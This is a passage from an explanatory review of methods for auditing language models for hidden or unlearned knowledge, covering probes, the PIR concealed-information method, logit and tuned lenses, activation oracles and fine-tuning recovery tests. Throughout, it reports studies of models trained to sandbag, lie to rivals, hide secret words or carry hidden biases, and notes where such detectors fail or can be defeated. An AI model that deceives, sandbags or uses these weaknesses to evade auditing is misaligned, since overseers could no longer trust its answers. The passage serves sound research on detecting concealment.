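The more flexible probe did barely better on the real task but much better on the random one. Limiting the size of the probe's network made it more selective, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, still presents random-label tasks as the control for this problem.

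To test whether a model holds particular facts, researchers can also keep all prompts about one person on the same side of the train-test split. Kaleem did this, so no probe was trained on prompts about a person it was tested on. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter version with models that learned an artificial grammar and then lost some of its rules. It trains probes only on sentences that follow the kept rules, then tests them on sentences that use the deleted ones. The probes can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rules in the same way as the kept ones. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may still hold the deleted rules in a different form.

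A probe can also succeed by picking up clues in the wording. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, judge whether conclusions followed from premises. A probe on its activations told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. When they removed the premises, so that there was nothing for the conclusions to follow from, the AUROC was still 0.82. Many of the false conclusions were true ones with a "not" added or removed, which apparently made them sound less plausible. For false conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them. That larger drop is much better evidence that the model had worked something out.

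In another experiment, models wrote their own conclusions, and probes were used to predict which were correct. Ten simple features of the written answer, such as its length, predicted this at least as well as the probes.

### Probes that read the output

Even a probe that does read the model's activations may track the answer the model is about to give instead of the true answer. The two are the same when a model answers honestly, so a probe trained on honest answers could have learned either.

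Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained to read the secret value from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so an auditor who used only the first probe could have wrongly concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth. The first probe had evidently learned to read the answer the model was supposed to give, which is always the opposite of the truth when the model is talking to a rival.

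Training on both kinds of conversation fixes the problem, but it requires examples of the model lying, labeled with the truth, which an auditor may not have. Jayabahu also gave the second probe about twice as many examples. Because the prompt states the secret value, the probe may only have found a copy of it. In a harder version, models had to work out the value by comparing two quantities. The probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated value by layer 4. Simple copying is therefore an unlikely explanation in that version, although the models lied less consistently.

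When two models, or one model under two prompts, each get their own probe, a difference in scores may come from the probes. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals. Training a new probe on honest answers for each wording gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe applied to all 14 never fell below 0.875. Much of the apparent variation therefore came from the probes. The same problem arises when one probe is trained before unlearning and another after it, so it is safer to report results from both a fixed probe and a newly trained one.

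Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a related ambiguity in probes meant to recognise correct answers, which often ranked wrong answers that the model judged right above right answers that it judged wrong. This is a smaller problem for an audit, since an auditor looking for concealment mainly wants to know which answer the model treats as right. But the auditor cannot use the probe's choice to check whether that answer is correct.

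A probe also has to beat the model's own output probabilities. In the experiment by Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, half of which called for "no", so it appeared not to know the answers. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" tended to be wider when "yes" was right, with an AUROC of 0.89, not far below the probe's 0.96. Moving the cut-off for this gap from zero to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without access to the activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.989 compared with 0.980 for the output scores.

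On factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues found a much larger advantage for internal scores. The tasks and measures differ too much to say which result is more typical. An auditor can run both tests on a particular model to find out which result applies to it.

### The concealed information test inside a model

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Hiskias Dingeto, September 2026) adapts the CIT to activations. Its method, *Probe of Internal Recognition* (PIR), presents a question with its answer options and measures how strongly the model responds to each option, using the wrong ones as decoys.

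PIR starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, much as a Japanese examiner starts with a playing card that the suspect has memorised. For each option, it records the list of activations at the option's last token, *x*. The *item-contrast direction*, *w*, is the average difference between right and wrong options:

*w* = average over known questions of (*x* of the right option − average *x* of the wrong options)

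For a new question, each option *j* gets the score

*r*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ · *w*

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The option with the highest score is the one PIR counts as recognised. The *divergence score* compares it with the model's actual answer:

*D* = highest *r* − *r* of the answer given

Suppose a layer had only two activations and each question three options. In one known question, the right option has activations (3, 1) and the wrong ones average (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). In another, the right option has (4, 4) and the wrong ones average (2, 1), a difference of (2, 3). The average of the two differences is *w* = (2, 1). A new question might then give these scores:

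| Option | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 |
| B | (3, 1) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 |
| C | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 |

PIR takes B as the recognised answer. If the model answers B, *D* is 0. If it answers C, *D* is 7 − 2 = 5, which suggests concealment. For a question the model doesn't know, the scores should be close together. If they were 4, 4 and 3, *D* could be at most 1.

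Dingeto calls the method reference-free because it needs no separately trained honest model and no outside collection of true and false statements. It does need an answer key for the practice questions, but ten questions were enough to find the concealed answer 82% of the time. A direction fitted on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 80% accurate on WMDP. An auditor could therefore fit the direction on harmless questions that the model has no reason to answer wrongly.

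### Concealing models and unlearned models

Dingeto first told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they knew the answers to. PIR picked the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions the models did not know, its accuracy was 0.28 to 0.40, slightly above the 0.25 expected from guessing, perhaps because the options contained clues or the models had partial knowledge. These unknown questions are the baseline for the results below.

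| Model | Accuracy of PIR | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B trained to sandbag | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Password-locked Gemma-2-9B | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Circuit-broken Gemma-2-9B | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B after RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after RMU | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after NPO | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Other researchers built the password-locked and circuit-broken models, so those results are more convincing than the ones for Dingeto's own sandbaggers. *Circuit breaking* trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it starts to produce unwanted content. This can make the model seem to have lost the knowledge, but PIR still found the right answers.

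PIR learns its direction from honest answers, so it could have had the problem that Jayabahu describes and tracked the model's choice instead of the right answer. But PIR usually picked the right option when the model lied, and a probe tracking the model's choice would have picked the wrong one. Using four options also helps, because with two, the right answer is always the one a lying model didn't choose. An ordinary two-option probe that Dingeto tried scored 0.985 by using this, but fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on lies.

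Both Gemma and Qwen had scored 0.85 before unlearning, so the fall to the baseline is large. The loss was less complete in Zephyr-7B, where accuracy on biology fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO. The loss also spread to other subjects. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry and from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology.

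Dingeto takes a fall to the baseline as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back. This includes knowledge that fine-tuning could restore. Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to restore most of the accuracy lost after RMU, and Kaleem found that probes and fine-tuning gave opposite results on the same models. PIR can therefore help to tell concealment from suppression, but a result at the baseline could mean either suppression or absence.

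### Detecting concealment without the answer

An auditor who doesn't know the right answers can use the divergence score. For this purpose, PIR takes the direction from an earlier version of the model, before anyone trained it to conceal. Dingeto tested how well *D* separates questions the model was hiding from questions it did not know. A question counted as known only if the earlier version answered it correctly in every rotation of the options. This excludes lucky guesses, but also half-known facts, which are probably harder to detect.

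The table gives the AUROC for each detector. The output-based detector uses only the model's output probabilities, for example how confident it was.

| Model | Divergence score | Output-based detector | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to sandbag | 0.718 | 0.645 | not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.892 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

These values are for single questions, whereas the AUROC of 0.85 for skin conductance in people is for a whole examination. Averaging *D* over many questions should separate models better than using a single question, but the auditor would then need to know what average to expect from an ignorant model.

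The password-locked and circuit-broken models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, so their outputs alone revealed a good deal. Activations matter more when a model lies confidently. Dingeto sorted one model's lies by confidence and compared them with its honest answers. From the least to the most confident lies, the output-based detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while the activation-based detector's stayed near 0.95.

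When a question isn't multiple choice, the auditor needs a set of candidate answers. For trivia questions, Dingeto collected answers that the model itself had produced, some of them under conditions that brought out its real ability. PIR identified the right answer for a sandbagging model 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a method that used only the text. A separate detector, which flags concealment when any candidate gets a high score, had an AUROC of 0.776. If an auditor can't get the model to produce the right answer even once, that answer won't be among the candidates, so PIR can't identify it.

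### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe may detect information that the model does not use to produce its answer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) identified the direction that a probe used to recognise memorised texts and removed it from one layer of Pythia-70M. The signal at that layer largely disappeared, but the model still recited the texts, and their log probability fell by no more than 0.12 nats per token.

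Dingeto tested the recognition direction by adding it to the activations for a wrong option, then checking whether the model chose that option. Gemma-2-9B did so 18.9% of the time. Random directions of the same size had this effect 0.5% of the time, and adding the direction for the option's letter never did. Phi-4 chose the wrong option 12.2% of the time when the recognition direction was added. So the direction influences answers but is not the only thing that determines them, and removing it did not show that the models need it.

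PIR requires a list of candidate answers, so it does not apply to open-ended reasoning. The divergence score also requires the model's earlier checkpoint, which outside auditors may not get. PIR cannot distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, and a model trained against the probe can defeat it. Dingeto trained several of the concealing models only once, so another training run might give different figures.

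### Information shared before and after unlearning

PIR looks for the answer to a particular question. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for a more general trace by measuring, in bits, how much a model's activations reveal about whether a text belongs to the forget set. If half the texts belong to the forget set, knowing whether a text belongs gives one bit of information.

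Their method, *partial information decomposition*, compares the original model with the unlearned one. It divides what the original model's activations reveal into two parts:

information in the original = information only in the original + information in both

They call the information found only in the original model *unlearned knowledge* and the information both models share *residual knowledge*. To estimate residual knowledge, they train one linear probe on each model to recognise forget texts, and require the two probes to give the same probability for every text. The better the probes predict under this restriction, the more information the models share. If a perfect prediction provides one bit of information and the probes are still uncertain by 0.6 bits on average, residual knowledge is 0.4 bits.

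For a Llama model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, they report these values in bits:

| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

Two checks support the residual score. A model retrained without the forget set scored only 0.002, so the wording of the texts does not by itself produce a high score. Models with higher scores were also easier to restore by fine-tuning. The correlations were 0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for an existing test of whether a model had seen a text.

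The original model is the same in every row, so by the equation above the two parts should add up to the same total each time. Instead, the total rises from 0.63 to 0.89. The estimates must therefore contain errors about as large as many of the differences between methods, which makes the exact values unreliable even if the ranking is roughly right.

A high residual score also does not necessarily mean that facts remain. Unlearning may leave a detectable pattern in the activations for forget texts, and if the original model recognised those texts too, the probes would count the overlap as shared information. Goel and colleagues note that their estimate is a lower bound, so a low score cannot prove that nothing is left.

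### Information that cannot reach the output

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how a fact can stay in a model's activations without affecting its output. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 7, 6 and 5. If moving the activations in some direction raises all the scores equally, whatever the model encodes along that direction doesn't affect its output.

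They proved two bounds. Let *S* be the fact, *R* the last layer's activations, *Z* the next token and *C* the text so far. *I* stands for the information that one thing gives about another, in nats:

*I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ ln(1 + *N* / *τ*²)

*I*(*S*; *Z* given *C*) ≤ *ε*² × *V*

Here *V* is the variance in how far different facts move the activations along the chosen direction, and *N* is a related measure of spread that equals *V* if the movements follow a bell curve. *τ*² is the variance of unrelated noise, and *ε* measures how unequally a step in that direction changes the token scores. If *N* and *V* are 3, *τ*² is 1 and *ε* is 0.1, the activations contain at least 0.69 nats (one bit) of information about the fact, while the output contains at most 0.03 nats. Unlearning could reduce *ε* by changing only the final step of the calculation, which would leave the information in the activations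 intact.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that real unlearning methods work this way. It assumes bell-shaped noise that is independent of the fact and the text. The lower bound is also uninformative for a fact with a fixed list of possible answers, such as 12 cities, because *N* is then zero, though the argument about equal scores still applies.

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for hidden information using *generative probes*. At each layer, they trained a copy of the model's final scoring step on 80% of the forget questions to write out answers from the activations, then tested it on the other 20%. On invented authors, news articles and hazardous biology, these probes generally recovered more than appeared in the unlearned models' normal output. For example, on a question about a news story whose answer was 2005, a model treated with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer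 28 produced 2005. RMU, which had done well against linear probes on WMDP, did worse than NPO against generative ones.

These probes are especially prone to learning the answers from their own training data instead of reading them from the model. For the Llama-2-7B model used on the news articles, the probe's final scoring step alone has about 131 million weights. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about only 20 authors, and the researchers describe splitting it by question, not by author. A probe may therefore have learned facts about an author from the training questions and used them to answer the test questions. The researchers compared the unlearned models with the original model but not with one that was never taught the material, so it is unclear how much of the recovered information was present before the probe was trained.

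Their own unlearning method partially tests whether generative probes measure real leftover knowledge. It trains a model so that the probes recover less from its activations. If the probes do measure leftover knowledge, fine-tuning should then bring back less too. It did on news articles, where the score for verbatim recall after fine-tuning was 26.8, compared with 41.5 for NPO. On TOFU, both methods scored 20.4 after fine-tuning.

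### Activation fragmentation

*The Geometry of Ignorance* compares activations directly, without training a probe. It takes a question about Harry Potter, replaces the identifying names, and subtracts the activations for the changed question from those for the original. The difference should mostly reflect what the model associates with Harry Potter, because the rest of the wording cancels out. The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. The paper calls this scattering *activation fragmentation*.

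To compute one score, researchers divide the questions into ten groups, find each group's average direction, scale these directions to length one, and average the squared distances between them. The squared distance is 0 for identical directions, 1 for directions 60 degrees apart, and 2 for perpendicular ones. In all ten models tested, the score was lower for 96 questions about Harry Potter than for 100 questions about TOFU's invented authors, by 1.2 on average.

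Knowledge may not be the only reason for that gap. The Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so 100 questions must cover at least five people. Replacing several unrelated names could scatter the differences even if the model knew about all of those people. The paper repeated the comparison with Star Wars but used the same invented authors as the unknown subject. Asking the same questions of a model that had learned about the authors and one that had not would be a better test.

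The paper also examined about 45 unlearned models to see whether fragmentation predicts how easily others can recover the knowledge. Worked examples in the prompt tended to recover less knowledge from models with more scattered directions (a correlation of −0.51). But related measures of scatter correlated with more recovery when researchers searched automatically for a triggering text (+0.45) or changed the activations directly (+0.48). The paper suggests that worked examples need one coherent direction to revive, while the other attacks benefit from having more directions to try, but it did not test this. For now, a high fragmentation score after unlearning could be a good or a bad sign, depending on how an attacker would try to recover the knowledge.

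## The logit lens and models that describe activations

The *logit lens* converts activations from an earlier layer into scores for words, using the same step that the model applies to its last layer's activations. It needs no training, so unlike a probe, it cannot learn the answers from labelled examples.

### Reading words from the middle layers

A layer does not replace the activations it receives but adds to them:

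*h*ₗ₊₁ = *h*ₗ + *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ)

Here *h*ₗ is the list of activations that layer *l* receives, and *F*ₗ(*h*ₗ) is what the layer adds. Because the activations are a running total, researchers can ask which word the model would have produced if the remaining layers had added nothing. They run a prompt through the model and save the activations at the last token after a chosen layer. They apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size. They then multiply the result by the *output matrix*, *W*, which holds a list of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and rank the tokens by score:

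LogitLens(*h*) = LayerNorm(*h*) × *W*

Suppose a developer taught a 12-layer model that Anna Kovel was born in Paris and then suppressed the fact. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only two activations and three possible words, and leaves out the normalisation. The output matrix holds (2, 1) for Paris, (0, 2) for Oslo and (1, 1) for Rome.

| After layer | Activations | Paris | Oslo | Rome | Probability of Paris |
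|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 21% |
| 8 | (3, 1) | 7 | 2 | 4 | 95% |
| 12 | (−2, 3) | −1 | 6 | 1 | 0.1% |

The last four layers add (−5, 2) to the activations, which lowers the score for Paris by 8 and raises the score for Oslo by 4. Someone who saw only the output would think the model had never learned the fact.

The lens detects only information that is already in the form the output matrix reads. If the right word ranks low at every layer, the model may still hold the fact in another form.

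### "Deleted" facts in 2023

A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the lens's readings moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used it to check whether deleting a fact had worked. They chose 587 facts that the model GPT-J could state. For each fact, they edited the weights of one layer so that the model gave a meaningless reply instead.

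They then looked for words whose probability rose or fell most between consecutive layers, and collected up to 20 candidates per fact. The deleted answer was among them 38% of the time. When they allowed only one candidate, it was right 18% of the time. In their illustration, "Spain" becomes one of the most probable words in the middle layers but is no longer one by the last layer.

These rates come from an old model and from edits to one fact at a time. They also include lucky guesses, since 20 candidates will often contain the answer to a question such as which language someone grew up speaking.

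Patil and colleagues also tried a defence that made the lens readings as even as possible across the vocabulary, so that no word stood out. It cut the success rate of logit-lens extraction from 38% to 2.4%. Rewording the question and sampling up to 20 answers still recovered 28% of the facts, so a model can pass a logit-lens test and still reveal the answer when prompted normally.

### The tuned lens

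In many models, the logit lens produces nonsense in the early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a sample text on which the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often the word the model had been given.

The logit lens can fail on early layers partly because later layers may add roughly the same amount to the activations regardless of the text. If the lens leaves that amount out, the output step receives numbers unlike those it normally handles. Early layers may also represent information in different directions from late ones, so the output matrix decodes it incorrectly.

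The *tuned lens* corrects for both problems with a *translator* for each layer:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*A* × *h* + *b*)

The matrix *A* converts the early layer's directions into those of the last layer, and *b* stands in for the missing average. For GPT-2 Small, each translator has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, which is enough to store facts of its own. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained the translators to reproduce the model's final probabilities rather than the correct answers, so a translator gains nothing by learning facts that the model does not express. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) notes that a lens trained on the true answers loses this guarantee.

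An auditor looking for suppressed knowledge can avoid two problems by fitting the translators to text that does not mention the forgotten facts. A translator fitted to the unlearned model's replies about those facts would learn to reproduce the suppression, and one fitted to the original model's replies might learn the facts itself. The auditor may also be able to fit the translators before unlearning and reuse them afterwards. Belrose and colleagues found that translators fitted to LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it, as translators fitted to Vicuna itself. This may not hold for unlearning, because Vicuna's training was not meant to hide anything.

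A right answer that appears in the middle layers and then fades does not prove suppression. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* gave ordinary models sequences from an artificial random process, for which the best possible predictions are known. Predictions read with the tuned lens were closest to the best possible ones in the early to middle layers and slightly further from them in later layers. To show that unlearning caused such a pattern, an auditor would need to compare the unlearned model with the original and with a reference model that was never taught the knowledge.

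### Asking a model about activations

Both lenses return a ranking of single tokens. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer, in ordinary sentences, questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the method. Its oracles are copies of the model under study with some extra training.

To question an oracle, an auditor gives the target model a prompt and saves its activations, usually from halfway through the layers. The oracle gets a separate prompt containing the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question such as "What is the secret word?" At each placeholder, software adds one of the target's activation lists, *v*, to the oracle's own activations, *h*:

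new *h* = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

The bars mean the length of a list, treated as an arrow on a graph. If *h* has length 5 and *v* is (6, 8), which has length 10, the software adds (3, 4). The oracle receives the direction of the target's activations at a size it can handle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the place the activations came from. The rest were questions about hidden instructions that the target had received and yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. None of the activations came from a model trained to keep a secret.

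The oracles nevertheless worked on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. They named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. Prompting alone did better than the oracles on one of the three families of secret-keeping models.

The oracles found less when the knowledge consisted of many separate facts. Karvonen and colleagues taught models the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave each model only a name and asked the oracle about that person. The oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An open model used as a reader without oracle training was correct about 5% of the time. The open models themselves correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so an oracle's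 failure to find a fact is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Confidence and lists of candidates

Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often guesses when it has little to go on. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether its confidence reveals which answers are guesses. They used models that each hid one of 20 words and asked each of four oracles 6,000 questions. The AUROC columns show how well the oracle's confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones:

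| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct choosing among 20 words | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC when choosing among 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

An oracle's written confidence score, from 0 to 100, was useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave 100 almost every time. Comparing the probabilities it assigned to the 20 candidate words worked far better, partly because most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password". With these excluded, the right word often had the highest probability.

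An auditor without a list can ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appears. With ordinary sampling settings, this gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89. Every target in the experiment had a secret, so these figures don't measure how often the method would flag a model without one. The list also always included the right word, as a well-informed examiner's list does in a concealed information test.

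### Blind spots

An auditor might expect an oracle to improve if it trains on activations from the very model under suspicion. In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The clearest results came from copies that gave hints about their word and had trained on nothing but this game:

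| Oracle trained on activations from | Hidden word named correctly |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, which every oracle read less accurately. The 94% is unusually high, probably because training on a single game leaves strong traces in the activations.

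An oracle tended to miss the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but never helped answer a training question.

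The hidden word still reached the oracle, since a linear probe could identify it from the oracle's activations, but the logit lens showed the word falling in rank through the later layers. The word's probability recovered the most when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23. That training had led the oracle, a tool for finding suppressed knowledge, to suppress the word.

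These experiments used one base model and five words. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…* reports a similar failure with two behavioural quirks. An oracle trained from a model that already had a quirk rarely identified it. Auditors can try to avoid the problem by training the oracle from an earlier version of the model, but this is hard if what they are looking for arose during the original training, as dangerous knowledge usually does. Such knowledge may cause less trouble than a secret word, because facts about viruses are not active in everything the model processes. Neither set of experiments tested dangerous knowledge.

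### The two tools in an investigator's hands

The AuditBench tests by Sheshadri and colleagues are closer to a real investigation, where an auditor rarely knows in advance that there is a secret word to look for. Each of the 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. An investigation succeeds if any guess is right.

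The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Adding the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles were among the best tools that use a model's internals, and they improved on chat for eight of the 14 behaviours. In one set of models, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat and 14 of 16 with an oracle. But the best prompting tool raised overall success to 58%. It used another model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text.

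On models trained more thoroughly against confessing, tools that use the models' internals lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on average. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a noisy tool could distract investigators, and that investigators could also fail to form the right hypothesis from relevant evidence.

This comparison may understate how well the logit lens tests for missing facts, because a birthplace or the name of a chemical may be a single word, while a secret loyalty is hard to recognise from single words. AuditBench also does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has something to find.

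### Whether the answer comes from the target or the reader

An oracle is a capable language model with its own knowledge. If it correctly answers a question about a virus, it may have read the answer from the target's activations or recognised the subject and answered from memory.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two earlier kinds of reader. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, much as an oracle is trained. Patchscopes inserts activations into a copy of the model that has had no additional training. On a common set of test questions, such as which currency a country uses, a Llama model that saw only the text averaged 64%, the same as LIT, which had the activations. Success on such questions is therefore not evidence that a reader has found anything in the activations.

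They then taught target models facts about invented people. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted the associations of their name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and taught the shuffled facts to another model, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The readers' answers about that model matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the shuffled ones it had learned, which means the readers were reporting what was plausible for the name. Both readers scored zero when the facts themselves used invented words.

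The reverse experiment matters most for a test of missing knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues taught the invented facts to the reader and not to the target. Depending on the subject, LIT still answered 12 to 45% of the questions correctly, and Patchscopes answered 24 to 50%. Lucky guesses explain part of this, because each subject had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes got many tries per question. Even so, an auditor would have wrongly recorded some of the facts as the target's knowledge.

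Later oracles read activations better, as their results on secret words show. Those words were absent from the text, and an oracle without the activations could have been right only one time in 20. But Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that oracles still rely heavily on nearby text. They collected 54 short passages that a model had written, word for word, both when a problem was complete and when it lacked necessary information. The oracle gave the same verdict in both situations for 53 of the 54 passages, and it never correctly identified the missing information.

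They also tried oracles on censored Qwen models. The oracle sometimes revealed more censored information without activations than with them. It had the same original training as its target, so it had already learned the facts, and its extra training had apparently weakened the censorship. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well.

Oracles do detect some things that the text doesn't show. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the writing. Newer training data may make oracles more dependable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports modest but significant reductions in invented and vague answers. For now, an auditor should ask the oracle every question again, once with no activations and once with activations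 from a reference model that was never taught the knowledge. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the oracle itself.

Another design is meant to tie the description more closely to the activations. In a *natural language autoencoder*, one model describes a set of activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four of these systems released by Anthropic. Using only the descriptions, another model picked the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Yet between 76% and 93% of the individual claims in the descriptions had no support in the text or contradicted it. The researchers also gave a system they had trained themselves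 activations from a sentence stating a singer's real name. It conveyed that the sentence was about a real name, but made up several different names.

More training improved the reconstructions but made unsupported claims more common. Lek and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding descriptions that narrowed down the possible activations, but at least 61% of claims still had no support in the text. Their measure doesn't show how many of these claims are false about the model, because a correct description of knowledge the model was hiding would also lack support in the text. An auditor looking for such knowledge would have to check each claim some other way.

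## Recovering knowledge by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for stored knowledge without interpreting activations. If a model's weights still hold a suppressed fact, a little more training may bring it back into the model's answers. But training can also teach new facts, so a model that has just trained on the sentence "Anna Kovel was born in Paris" will name her birthplace correctly whether or not its weights already held that fact.

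### The split-facts test

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger distinguished recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge by training models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing most of them doesn't help anyone work out the rest. For example, one invented person's birth year gives no clue to another's. Researchers first apply unlearning to all the facts, then train the unlearned model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. If it answers far more of these questions correctly than it did before this training, the training cannot have supplied the answers, so the weights must have held them all along.

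The test works best if unlearning has mainly taught the model a general habit, such as garbling anything about birth years. Training on some people's birth years weakens that habit, so the model also starts giving correct birth years for people who weren't in the training data for the test.

Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean to remove a fact completely. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Suppose it had begun in 1949 instead, and a model had learned that date. If unlearning removes the date, the model's final weights should be the same in either case, apart from random variation in training. In symbols:

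*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *Y* is the answer, *θ* is the model's weights before unlearning, *U*(*θ*) is its weights afterwards, and *I* is the mutual information between two variables. Nobody can calculate *I* for a real model, but high accuracy on the held-out facts shows that it is well above zero.

The test needs a control, because training on one set of questions can improve a model's answers to similar questions even if it knows none of the facts. It may learn the answer format, or learn that the longest option is often right. The control is a never-taught reference that gets exactly the same extra training. Suppose three models train on the birth years of 400 invented people and then answer four-option questions about 100 others, with these invented results:

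| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught any of the facts | 25 | 29 | 4 |
| Taught the facts, then unlearned | 27 | 78 | 51 |
| Taught the facts, no unlearning | 95 | 96 | 1 |

The *relearning gain* is the rise in accuracy on the held-out forgotten facts. It was 51 points for the unlearned model and 4 points for the never-taught model, so the extra training explains only a small part of the unlearned model's gain. The scores of 29 and 78 each have a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so chance cannot explain the difference, though a gain of 10 points would have been ambiguous.

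### What researchers recovered in 2024

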